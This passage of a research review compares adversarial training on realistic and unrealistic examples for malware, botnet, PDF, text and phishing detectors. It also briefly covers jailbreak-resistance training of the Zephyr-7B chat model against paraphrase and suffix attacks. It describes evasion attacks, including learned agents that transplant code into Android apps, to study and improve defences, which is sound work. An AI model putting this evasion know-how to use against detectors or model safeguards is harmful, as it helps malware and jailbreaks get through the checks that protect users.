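In the extended version of the problem-space paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) reported that unrealistic examples reduce clean performance while realistic ones preserve it. Bostani and colleagues agree about the realistic examples, but find that the harm from unrealistic ones depends on the model and is small or absent for neural networks. But MalConv, the Windows detector that reads raw bytes, is also a neural network, and it missed more ordinary malware after greedy training on broken programs.

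### Do more impossible examples help?

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that quadrupling the number of impossible examples did not make their random forest for detecting Windows malware more robust. Bostani and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Robustness usually rose as they increased the share of malware that the attack could alter during training from 10% to 100%, with a budget of 50 flipped features. Neural networks became more robust with little loss of clean performance. The linear SVM with DREBIN features exceeded 60% relative robustness under PGD training, but its clean performance fell sharply.

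The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers added examples in different ways. The first batch of Windows examples had not measurably improved the forest, and more of the same kind, made before retraining, were unlikely to help. In adversarial training, the attack runs repeatedly on the current model, so a larger share of adversarial examples means more examples of its remaining weaknesses.

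Fresh examples can't be the whole answer. The text classifiers were trained on new misspellings in every epoch, and even four times as many didn't bring them level with the classifiers trained on synonyms. A large share of adversarial examples isn't always needed. GreedyBlock altered only one file per training batch and produced the most robust Windows detector in its comparison. Bostani and colleagues advise starting with a small share and raising it while watching performance on clean data, and keeping it low for linear models.

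Making each example more extreme improved robustness less reliably than adding more examples. The neural networks showed no steady trend in robustness as the number of flipped features rose from 5 to 100. When PGD's budget for the DREBIN detectors was raised as high as 800, most results stayed the same or got worse, though the decision tree became somewhat more robust against PK-Greedy.

Defenders also did not need to train on the examples that fool the model most confidently. Of 240 models trained on JSMA, 120 were more robust against the realistic attacks than their PGD-trained counterparts. JSMA often did better for neural networks, and PGD did better for linear models with DREBIN features. In the min-max view of adversarial training, a stronger inner attack should make the model more robust across the whole set of permitted changes. The realistic attacks cover only part of that set, so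 a stronger inner attack may not give more protection against them.

### Training on the features that attackers change

To find out why some training carried over, Bostani and colleagues plotted how often each feature changed during training against how often it changed during a realistic attack. For neural networks with RAMDA features, EvadeDroid training often changed many of the same features as EvadeDroid and PK-Greedy attacks. JSMA training showed a similar overlap, although its examples were unrealistic. The botnet study had explained the success of PGD training in much the same way.

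The plots cover only combinations where training worked. Evidence of little overlap where training failed would strengthen the theory, especially for the network that gained 0.3 points against EvadeDroid after PK-Greedy training. The high overlap among successes could also occur if all these attacks changed the same popular features whether or not training worked.

They also tested an alternative explanation, that robust models have smoother decision boundaries. They measured roughness by making small random changes to training examples and checking how often the prediction changed. For decision trees hardened with PGD, robust accuracy against PK-Greedy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the budget rose from 50 flips to 55, then recovered to 49.2% at 60. Roughness was similar at all three budgets (0.16, 0.13 and 0.17), so it can't explain these large changes in accuracy.

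A swing that large makes it risky to rely on any single decision-tree score. The researchers argue that repeating every experiment isn't feasible in a study this large, and recommend fixing the random seeds instead. With fixed seeds, others can reproduce a score but can't tell how much it would change with different seeds. The neural networks' scores varied much less in the same test, from 55.7% to 58.6%. The 48-point gap against EvadeDroid is therefore probably real, but the four-point gap against PK-Greedy could be due to the choice of seeds.

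Bostani and colleagues therefore recommend realistic examples for neural networks with dense features, and unrealistic ones only for non-linear models with sparse features. They advise against unrealistic examples for linear models. Their recommendation of realistic examples is based on one collection of apps and two attacks.

Another option is to generate feature vectors that obey the rules of real apps without building any apps. Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in an earlier Android study by learning the domain constraints in feature space. Handwritten constraints brought no measurable benefit in the Windows experiment, so better constraints are worth trying. Rubik's experiments didn't include this kind of example, so they don't show whether it would combine JSMA's broad protection with PK-Greedy's small loss of clean performance.

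### One competition, two kinds of attack

A 2025 competition tested the same Android detectors against both feature-space and problem-space attacks. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules, the results and their own entry. To qualify, a detector had to flag no more than 1% of harmless apps as malware.

In the feature-space track, a genetic search guided by the detector's score flipped up to 100 entries of the DREBIN vector. In the problem-space track, a similar search edited real apps by injecting features from harmless apps and disguising names in the code. It used only edits that a tool could apply without corrupting the app, and it had no information about which features the detector used. The table shows the percentage of malicious apps that each detector caught.

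| Detector | No attack | 25 flipped features | 100 flipped features | Edited apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

DREBIN here is the original linear detector that gave the feature set its name. SecSVM is a linear detector that spreads its weights evenly over many features, and C-PCT is a neural network designed for continual updating. C-PCT detected almost none of the attacks that flipped features, but it caught three times as many edited apps as SecSVM. A defender who chose between the two on the feature-space results would have picked SecSVM, which did worse against the realistic attack.

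DeepTrust did best in both tracks, though its problem-space result comes from the researchers' own test rather than an official entry. It passes each app through two neural networks in sequence, and only one of them determines the final score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained both networks on altered feature vectors, one much more heavily than the other, and never on edited apps. They restricted which features could be flipped, because removing some would break an app, whereas adding an unused permission would not. Tong and colleagues similarly held conserved features fixed for PDF malware.

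DeepTrust lost less than one point of detection when the attacker edited real apps. This is encouraging for training on vectors, but it doesn't show that the training was responsible, because the researchers didn't test a version without adversarial training against edited apps. DeepTrust's design also makes it hard for an attacker using a step-by-step search to tell which network to fool, and both tracks used that kind of search.

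The feature-space tests compare versions of the detector, and they show that a model can appear more robust partly because it flags more harmless apps. Adversarial training raised the share of malware that a plain neural network caught under 25 feature flips from 15.3% to 31.4%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.38% to 1.06%, just over the competition's limit. In the final system, the heavily trained network alone caught 47.0% of the malware and flagged 1.7% of harmless apps, while the lightly trained one caught 17.0% and flagged 0.44%. Combining them kept most of the higher detection rate and stayed within the limit.

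Training on vectors also caused some networks to miss more than half of unaltered malware. This happened when the attack used in training could flip 75 or 100 of the most sensitive features and worked on each batch ten times. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues suspect that such aggressive changes produced vectors too unlike any real app for the networks to learn from.

### More varied working examples

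PK-Greedy's examples may have protected so narrowly because they were all alike. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REPLICANT* by replacing the greedy search with an agent that learns to evade detectors through reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to prefer those that earn a reward. Both attacks transplant pieces of code from the same stock, so they differ only in how they choose the pieces.

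When hardening a detector, the agent can see the detector's score. With $s_t$ for the app's feature vector after $t$ transplants, its reward for the next one is five times the resulting drop in the malware score:

$$5\,\big(\text{score}(s_t) - \text{score}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Training a detector goes as follows:

1. Train a new agent against the current detector.
2. Collect every altered version that gets past the detector while the agent is learning, including those from its early, clumsy attempts.
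3. Add these versions to the training data and retrain the detector.
4. Repeat for 15 rounds, doubling the agent's training every five rounds because evasion becomes harder.

In this way, the researchers hardened seven types of detector with DREBIN features. They also hardened the same seven on the greedy attack, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender. The last two rows leave out the two linear detectors and are calculated from the published scores.

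| Detectors | Training | Greedy attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Greedy | 35.6 | 62.4 |
| All seven | Learned | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Five non-linear | Greedy | 20.0 | 57.7 |
| Five non-linear | Learned | 19.0 | 10.2 |

Training on the learned attack protected against both attacks, and on average it protected better against the greedy attack than greedy training did. That advantage comes almost entirely from the linear detectors. The greedy attack still evaded the ordinary SVM every time after 15 rounds of training on greedy examples. Among the non-linear detectors, the two kinds of training worked about equally well against the greedy attack, but greedy training protected much less well against the learned attack.

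McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of the agent's examples. The greedy search is deterministic and keeps reusing a small set of code pieces, while a learning agent tries many ways to evade the detector with each malicious app. This explanation is plausible, but the agent's training also supplies many versions of every app, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A fairer test would train the detector on the same number of examples from each attack.

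Both sets of examples were realistic, so realism can't explain the difference. Training on them also reduced clean performance on average this time. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after greedy training and 74.8 after training on the learned attack. SecSVM's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while one of the neural networks lost nothing. Realistic examples can therefore cause the same harm that Bostani and colleagues found when linear models trained on impossible ones, if the training is strong enough to change the model substantially.

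Malware also changes over time, and updating a hardened detector can undo its protection. McFadden and colleagues updated their detectors with 400 ordinary apps a month. The average success rate of an attacking agent that had trained earlier and no longer adapted rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When they also added new adversarial examples made from each month's malware, the rate was only 0.6%, and the updates improved ordinary detection almost as much.

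Updating does little against edits that the defender doesn't have. In another experiment, the researchers hardened detectors with only half the stock of code. An agent restricted to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on the learned attack and 49.5% against those trained on the greedy one. With access to the full stock, it succeeded 91.3% and 96.1% of the time, respectively. Varied examples had prepared the detectors for new combinations of familiar code, but hardly at all for unfamiliar code.

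The same limitation may explain why one network gained only 0.3 points against EvadeDroid. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid differ in the edits they make as well as in how they search. When McFadden and colleagues gave the greedy and learned attacks the same stock of code, the learned attack evaded a greedy-trained network of the same published design as the one in Rubik only 12.1% of the time. Impossible examples aren't tied to any stock of code, which could explain why JSMA training carried over to EvadeDroid. McFadden and colleagues didn't train any detectors on impossible examples, so nobody has tested whether such detectors would resist attacks better when an attacker finds new code to transplant.

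## The conditions under which unrealistic examples protect

Training on unrealistic examples protected botnet detectors fully, helped text classifiers partly and did nothing for a random forest that detects Windows malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from these cases that there is no general trade-off between how realistic training examples are and how well they protect. They think unrealistic examples help only if they change the same features as realistic ones and move inputs in the same direction and about as far.

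The researchers arrived at these conditions after seeing the results, and the three cases also differed in model, training method and data. The conditions are therefore a hypothesis, which the four other cases can help test.

### Measuring direction and distance

Suppose that an unrealistic attack changes the vector $x$ by $\delta_u$ and a realistic attack changes it by $\delta_r$. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

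$$\cos(\delta_u, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_u \cdot \delta_r}{|\delta_u|\,|\delta_r|}$$

It is 1 when the two changes point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Dyrmishi and colleagues average it over all the original examples.

Raw distances mean different things in different datasets, so the researchers introduced a relative measure, aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

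Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered vector, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest correctly classified original example of the class the attacker wants. For malware, $x^{nn}$ is the nearest harmless file that the detector recognizes as harmless. A score of 0.5 means the attack moved the malicious file by half its distance to that neighbour.

For botnet traffic and Windows malware, the researchers calculated both measures from the feature vectors. For text, they used the vectors in the classifier's last hidden layer.

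### Direction in a linear model

A linear detector shows how direction and distance combine. It gives each file the score $w \cdot x + b$ and classifies the file as malicious when the score is positive.

1. An attacker who can change everything does best by moving the file directly against $w$. A change of length $u$ then lowers the score by $u|w|$.
2. A realistic attacker can move only in feasible directions. Let $Pw$ be the part of $w$ that lies in those directions. A realistic change of length $r$ lowers the score by at most $r|Pw|$.
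3. These two best changes point along $-w$ and $-Pw$, so the cosine between them is

$$c = \frac{w \cdot Pw}{|w|\,|Pw|} = \frac{|Pw|}{|w|}$$

4. The realistic attack therefore lowers the score by at most $r\,c\,|w|$. If training has made the detector withstand every unconstrained change of length $u$, the realistic attack is sure to fail as long as

$$\frac{r}{u} \times c \leq 1$$

If $w = (3, 4)$ and the attacker can change only the first feature, then $|w| = 5$, $|Pw| = 3$ and the cosine is 0.6. A detector that withstands every unconstrained change of length 1 can lose 5 points of score and still call the file malicious. The attacker can remove at most 3 points per unit of distance, so the protection holds up to a distance of 5/3, about 1.67 times the training size. The containment argument guarantees protection only up to a distance of 1.

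In a linear model, a lower cosine makes the realistic attack weaker, and at a cosine of 0 the attacker's changes don't affect the score. So to defeat a linear model that has learned to resist unconstrained changes, the attacker has to move further, not just in a different direction. The same reasoning works when distance means the number of flipped features, because an attacker who can flip only certain features can't do more damage with ten flips than one who can flip any ten.

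This protection can make a detector perform worse overall. At a distance of 1, the real attacker could remove only 3 points, but training required a margin of 5. A linear detector may have to move its whole boundary toward the harmless files to gain the extra 2 points. That fits the Android results, where PGD training made some linear detectors much more robust but lowered their F1 scores by up to 20 points.

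In a non-linear model, training on unrealistic examples can fail to protect against a realistic attack that moves in a different direction. Suppose that a detector's score is the smaller of two features, and a malicious file has the values (3, 1). An unconstrained attack evades the detector by lowering the second feature by just over 1. A real attacker can change only the first feature and has to lower it by just over 3. Retraining on the unconstrained examples may stop the detector from relying on the second feature, but it doesn't protect the first, because none of those examples changed it. The realistic attack still succeeds, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0 here too.

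Training corrects a non-linear boundary only where the examples fall, so repeating the attack after retraining matters. A new unconstrained attack on the retrained detector would expose the weakness in the first feature if its budget allowed a change of more than 3.

### The published measurements

The values of $(r/u) \times c$ below are only illustrative. They are calculated from averages published by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who didn't calculate this product themselves, and they use aggressiveness as a proxy for distance. The last column is the share of the gain from realistic training that unrealistic training achieved.

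| Case | Cosine | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Product | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 31–48% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 24–36% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 3.6 | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 3.7 | 100% |
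| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | about 800 | about 0 |

The text classifiers got only partial protection even though they meet the linear bound, while the botnet detectors got full protection without meeting it. Direction and distance therefore don't explain the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive because their scores differ by at most 0.41, but on Neris and Virut, FENCE moved the records about four times as far as PGD did.

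The text measurements are a poor test of whether different attacks move texts in the same direction. A classifier's last layer arranges texts mainly by class, and the final decision depends on where a text lies along that arrangement, so any attack that makes a negative review look positive has to move it the same way. A cosine of 0.89 in that layer doesn't mean that misspellings and synonyms affect the earlier layers alike. Training can make those layers process "pKorly" correctly without changing how they process "faintly".

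Meeting the bound guarantees protection, but training can also work when the bound isn't met. There are two likely reasons it worked anyway for the botnet detectors. First, the averages probably describe attacks on the undefended detectors, since FENCE hardly ever succeeded against the hardened ones, and PGD could move records further as the detector improved during adversarial training. Second, training can reduce the weight of a feature instead of moving the boundary away. If the weight of the first feature in the linear example fell from 3 to 0, an attacker who could change only that feature could change it by any amount without effect. A botnet detector that stops relying on traffic from port 443 would gain the same kind of protection.

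The Windows figures also have problems. For aggressiveness, the paper lists a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2, and a mean of 42.26 and a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED. With 1,500 examples and no negative values, a mean of 0.02 can't have a standard deviation above 0.8, so the two standard deviations are probably swapped. AIMED's mean would then come largely from a few extreme examples. This could happen if some malicious files had a harmless neighbour with almost the same vector, since aggressiveness is calculated by dividing by the distance to that neighbour. The product of 800 may therefore be far from typical.

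The cosines for Windows are also suspicious. PGD changed nearly every feature and MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies, yet both, like MoEvA2 without constraints, have a mean cosine of 0.39 with AIMED and a standard deviation of 0.17. The researchers may have compared the altered vectors instead of the changes. All three attacks barely moved the files, so their altered vectors would be nearly identical to the originals and give nearly identical cosines. The botnet figures fit this explanation too, since the cosine was highest for Rbot, where both attacks moved the records least. If this explanation is right, the cosines are weak evidence about the direction of the changes.

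The paper didn't measure shared features for text, so its only evidence for the third condition comes from the botnet and Windows cases.

### Theory and measurements of transfer

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) give a more general theory in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They call the changes allowed in training the source $S$ and the changes available to the attacker the target $T$. If $T$ lies within $S$, the containment argument applies. Their main result covers attackers who can also make changes outside $S$.

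They split a model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into an internal vector, and a classifier that reads this vector. The variation of $h$ is how far apart an attacker can push two versions of the same input, averaged over the data:

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\right]$$

With $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the average worst-case losses under the two sets of changes, the bound is

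$$L_T - L_S \leq \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how fast the loss and the classifier's output can change. A model whose internal vector barely moves under the real attack is thus nearly as safe from it as from the attack used in training.

Dai and colleagues define an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change in $S$ and others too, but realistic and unrealistic attacks usually overlap only partly, since each can produce vectors that the other can't. The inequality, which has no term for realism, still holds because both sets include the unaltered input. $L_S$ is therefore at least the loss on unaltered inputs, and $L_T$ can exceed that loss by at most $\rho\sigma V(h, T)$.

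A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't calculate $V(h, T)$, so the researchers reduce the variation under $S$ and assume that this limits the variation under $T$. For a linear model, $h(x) = w \cdot x$, unconstrained changes of length $u$ give a variation of $2u|w|$, and feasible changes of length $r$ give $2r|Pw|$. The ratio of the second to the first is $(r/u) \times c$, the same product as before. A non-linear model has no such fixed ratio. In the example with two features, retraining could remove all sensitivity to one feature without changing the sensitivity to the other.

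When Dai and colleagues added a penalty on variation to perceptual adversarial training for image models, robust accuracy against attacks based on perceptual distance improved by 21%. Perceptual training had been weak against these attacks, and the strongest one left the original model with almost no accuracy. The tests used digital attacks on images, so they don't show whether the penalty would help against edited malware.

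Experiments on images confirm that training against one type of attack can fail to protect a model against other types, and can even make it more vulnerable to them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types on adversarially trained models. They trained some models on elastic deformations, which warp a picture by shifting parts of it slightly. Training on large deformations generally made models more accurate against large deformations but less accurate against every other type of attack.

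Kang and colleagues saw the effect only because they varied the size of the attacks. They also show that a badly chosen range of sizes can make one type of attack look stronger than it is, so a comparison at a single budget, such as the botnet experiment, can be misleading about transfer.

### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the main experiments. Its figures come from Wu et al. (images), Dékány et al. (the chat model), Lucas et al. (the Windows detector that reads raw bytes), Dyrmishi et al. (text, botnets and the Windows forest), Tong et al. (PDFs) and Bostani et al. (Android). The share of protection is the gain from unrealistic training divided by the gain from training on the realistic attack, calculated from the published scores.

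| Case | Unrealistic training | Realistic attack | Share of protection | Clean cost | Transfer to other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: road signs | Faint pixel noise | Stickers | Unknown: no model trained on stickers. Noise gained 17.5 points, artificial rectangles 65.5 | About 2 points | On faces, noise training reduced robustness to small patches |
| Text | Misspellings | Synonyms (TextFooler) | 12–31% | Up to 4 points | 36–56% of the gain against another synonym attack |
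| Language model: Zephyr-7B | Shifted embeddings | Paraphrases; suffixes | 74%; 85% | Answered 49 points fewer harmless requests | Some attack worked on 67.5% of requests, compared with 77.5% after either realistic training |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | FENCE | 100% | Up to 1.2 points of AUC | Untested |
| Windows: random forest | PGD; MoEvA2 | AIMED | About 0 | None | Untested |
| Windows: raw bytes | Broken programs (GreedyBlock) | IPR; Disp; Kreuk | 84%; 94%; over 100% | None | All three attacks were new to the model |
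| PDF: three detectors | Free feature changes | EvadeML | 58%; 71%; 104% | Fewer detections at strict false-alarm limits | Usually better than EvadeML training |
| Android: neural network, DREBIN features | JSMA | PK-Greedy | 93% | None | Gained 48.4 points against EvadeDroid, compared with 0.3 after PK-Greedy training |

These shares are only roughly comparable. Unrealistic training looks better when the realistic alternative is weak, which is how GreedyBlock exceeded 100% against the Kreuk attack. Dropout also helped GreedyBlock. Even so, the two Windows rows range from no protection to nearly all of it, so the domain alone doesn't determine whether unrealistic examples protect.

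The language model is a difficult case for the three conditions. Jailbreaks and training perturbations change the input by different distances and often change different tokens, yet training on shifted embeddings gave 74% and 85% of the protection. The jailbreaks and perturbations might be similar deeper in the network, but the main comparison didn't measure that. If similarity in any layer counts, the conditions become much harder to disprove.

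### Competing explanations

**Shared features** are the best supported of the three conditions. PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same botnet feature, and JSMA training on Android often changed features that the realistic attacks also changed. But sharing features isn't enough. On Windows, PGD could change all but 141 of the 24,222 features and changed almost all of those it could, so it must have changed most of the features that AIMED did, but it changed them too little to help the forest. An explanation based on shared features must also include how much the training changes them and whether the model depends on them.

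McFadden and colleagues attribute differences in protection to how many of the possible attack paths the training examples cover. Coverage is different from how widely the examples are spread, though. In plots of the Windows data, MoEvA2's examples were scattered while PGD's formed two clusters, and neither set protected the forest. PGD's botnet examples formed small, isolated groups and protected completely. Protection seems to depend on whether the examples reach the weaknesses that real attackers use. Any failure can be attributed to poor coverage afterwards, so the explanation is useful only if someone measures coverage before testing the defence.

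**The feature representation.** In the PDF study, the share of protection rose from 58% with 6,087 features to just over 100% with 135. In a more controlled comparison on Android, Bostani and colleagues hardened 20 neural networks on each feature set, using JSMA with different budgets. Against PK-Greedy, 12 of the networks with 10,000 features scored above 50%, compared with 17 of those with 379. Fewer features therefore seem to help, but the number of features doesn't explain the differences between cases. JSMA achieved 93% of the realistic gain with 10,000 features, while misspellings achieved much less on text classifiers.

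The training data also matter. Bostani and colleagues found that detectors trained on the APIGraph apps were often more accurate and more robust than those trained on DREBIN20. In plots, malicious and harmless apps were further apart in APIGraph than in DREBIN20. That would leave more room to add altered malware during training before it overlaps with the harmless apps.

**The type of model matters.** Unrealistic training harms linear detectors more, as the linear example suggests. Bostani and colleagues add that a linear model may lose its protection against earlier adversarial examples as it adjusts to new ones, because every adjustment moves the whole boundary. Random forests can benefit from repeated training, which the forest in the Windows failure didn't get. McFadden and colleagues hardened an Android forest over 15 rounds until their learned attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time.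 They used realistic examples, so the result doesn't show that unrealistic ones would have worked.

**Anchoring to the domain.** This explanation has the strongest evidence, because in the PDF study Tong and colleagues changed only one property of the training examples. When they kept the few features that the malware needs fixed, two detectors became much more robust to EvadeML, even though most of the examples were still unrealistic.

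The linear example helps explain this, because holding the second feature fixed makes the training attack move along the first, as the real attacker does. The cosine rises to 1, and the detector needs a margin of 3 instead of 5 for the same distance. Training no longer defends against changes that are useless to an attacker, or moves the boundary to catch files that have lost their malicious part. The PDF detectors did recover most of the clean performance they had lost under unconstrained training. In a non-linear detector, fixing features also forces the training attack to search for other weaknesses, which would explain the gain in robustness.

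Domain constraints don't always have this effect. MoEvA2's constraints on Windows files added no measurable protection, and its search changed only byte frequencies with or without the constraints. Tong and colleagues' constraints changed which examples the attack could produce. A constraint is probably useful only if it redirects the search toward weaknesses that real attackers can exploit.

All of these explanations require an attack that finds errors in the model being trained. Raw-byte detectors, object detectors and language models all gained far less from examples that missed their weaknesses than from examples that exploited them. Dyrmishi and colleagues compare unrealistic examples with realistic ones, but their conditions leave out whether either kind exploits the model's current weaknesses. PGD attacked the botnet detectors directly and repeatedly, whereas for the Windows forest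 it attacked a substitute model only once. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the two cases.

Unrealistic examples can fail to protect a model even when they come from repeated attacks on the right network. Li and colleagues used PGD this way to train a Windows detector that reads programs as images, but saw no clear benefit against MalGuise, an attack that makes a different kind of change. The examples have to expose weaknesses in the current model that the real attack can also use.

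Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest testing their conditions directly by steering an unrealistic attack so that its examples have high cosine similarity to a sample of realistic ones and are similarly aggressive. The seven main comparisons varied several properties at once. If researchers varied one at a time, they could find out which properties make unrealistic examples protective.

### How realism can narrow protection

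A realistic attack uses only some of the edits open to attackers, so training on it can leave a detector exposed to other equally realistic attacks, even when the model is linear. With $w = (3, 4)$ again, suppose one attack can change only the first feature and another only the second. A detector trained to withstand the first attack at a distance of 1 needs a margin of only 3, but the second attack lowers the score by 4 at the same distance and gets through. Training on unconstrained changes of that size would require a margin of 5, which is enough to stop both.

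Real training may widen this gap because it also changes the weights. The detector can most easily resist changes to the first feature by relying less on it and more on the second, which makes the detector more vulnerable to the attack left out of training.

The PDF and Android results follow this pattern. Training on EvadeML left most PDF detectors vulnerable to reverse mimicry, and training on PK-Greedy left an Android neural network vulnerable to EvadeDroid. Training on unrealistic examples protected better in both cases. JSMA and the free feature changes were not limited to one tool's edits, so the detectors had to resist a wider range of changes.

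Training on realistic examples can also protect against attacks not used in training. Training on TextFooler also protected text classifiers against PWWS, and with RAMDA's features, training on EvadeDroid protected Android neural networks against PK-Greedy. McFadden and colleagues got broad protection by training on their learned attack. The learned attack evaded an Android random forest trained on the greedy attack 77.4% of the time, while the greedy attack evaded one trained on the learned attack only 3.7% of the time. Both forests had trained on realistic examples made from the same stock of code.

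## What realism costs defenders and attackers

Unrealistic training examples are attractive mainly because they are faster to generate, but how much faster depends on the domain. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the realistic attacks took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack on the same task.

| Task | Attack | Realistic | Seconds per example | Relative time |
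|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these speeds, one machine takes about 19 hours to make the 1,500 AIMED examples that protected the Windows random forest, compared with 3 seconds for 1,500 PGD examples. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say AIMED takes one to two minutes per file, which would bring the total to 25 to 50 hours.

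The researchers used only 1,500 files because AIMED is slow. Their training set contained about 6,150 malicious files, and a single AIMED pass over all of them would take about 77 hours. Full min-max training needs many passes, and ten would take more than a month. Extra machines would reduce the time but not the total computation.

Realistic adversarial examples of botnet traffic take little time to generate. About 1,060 of the 143,000 Neris training records came from the botnet. FENCE, which produces realistic examples, could alter all of them in about 17 minutes, and PGD, which produces impossible ones, could do so in about 2. Over ten passes, PGD would save roughly two and a half hours. Training on impossible examples protected these detectors fully, but the defender would easily have had time to generate realistic ones.

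Unrealistic examples can also be slow to make. MoEvA2 never builds a file, but its genetic search takes 36 seconds per example. The 6,000 MoEvA2 examples that failed to protect the forest would take 60 hours to make, more than three times as long as the 1,500 AIMED examples that succeeded.

Detectors that read raw bytes take the most computing time to harden with working malware. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues needed 30 seconds to a few hours per example. Spreading the work over thirteen servers cut one training pass from several months to one to ten days. In 2024, Lucas and colleagues estimated that this kind of training took 12 to 463 days of processor time per model, with 174 days for the best-performing one. Testing a model took another 1 to 35 days.

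### The cost of people's time

These figures leave out the work of designing the attack. PGD is available ready-made in standard software libraries. MoEvA2 needs an expert to write the domain constraints as formulas, and moving FENCE to a new domain means rewriting most of its components. AIMED needs an isolated sandbox so that the malware can't damage the researchers' systems. Dyrmishi and colleagues found few domains where anyone had designed a realistic attack, and fewer still where the code was public.

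Researchers rarely measure how much money or human effort attacks and defences take. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

In a 2021 phishing contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Ranking teams by queries alone leaves out the extra time the winners took.

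### One working file is enough

An attacker needs only one altered file that works, while a defender has to prepare for every file an attacker might produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate that attackers in their three domains need up to four runs per success on average, or about three minutes with AIMED. For Android, Pierazzi and colleagues report that altering a malicious app to evade a hardened detector takes less than two minutes on average.

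Hardening raises the attacker's cost by making each run less likely to succeed. If a run takes time $t$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time per success is

$$C = \frac{t}{p}$$

AIMED succeeded on 23.75% of files against the undefended Windows forest, which works out to about 4 runs and 3 minutes per success. After the forest was trained on AIMED's examples, the success rate fell to 4.76%, or about 21 runs and 16 minutes per success. Making the examples took the defender 19 hours and added about 13 minutes to each successful attack. These estimates apply only if an attacker whose file fails can switch to another that is equally likely to succeed, since an attacker with only one malicious program may never get it through.

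The exchange is better for the defender than it looks, because the defender hardens the model once and every attacker then has to face it. After about 90 successful attacks, the attackers' combined extra time matches the defender's. The harder problem is covering attacks the model wasn't trained on. A different tool may get past the hardened forest in three minutes, just as Android detectors hardened over 15 rounds mostly failed once the attacker had new code to transplant.

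Computing time may also matter less to an attacker than avoiding notice. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose first layers aim to block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries. Attackers have to get past every layer, and the system doesn't respond immediately. Sixteen minutes of computing costs almost nothing, but 21 runs that each query the detector many times could alert a system like that to the attack.

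### How real attackers evade detection

Most attacks studied in research assume far more technical effort than known attackers make. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained a security company's data on some 9,000 phishing pages that its detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

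Neither kind of adversarial training seems like the right fix for most of those pages, because the detector mainly lacked similar training data. Newer examples of ordinary phishing might have helped more.

This is still weak evidence that sophisticated attacks don't happen. A successful evasion may go unnoticed and never reach an incident database, and the researchers say they can't yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) supports the claim for network intrusion detectors, but partly by restating the earlier finding. It adds that outsiders can't normally see such a detector's gradients or query it. According to the paper, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers, so defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they require.

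Evasion can also make an attack less effective. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, asked 470 people to tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. Pages with three of the four lab-made alterations fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages, but people spotted pages with the fourth, typos, more often. The study also included phishing pages from the web that had evaded a commercial detector with tricks such as blurry logos and background patterns. People spotted these more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they probably did better than people would in daily life.

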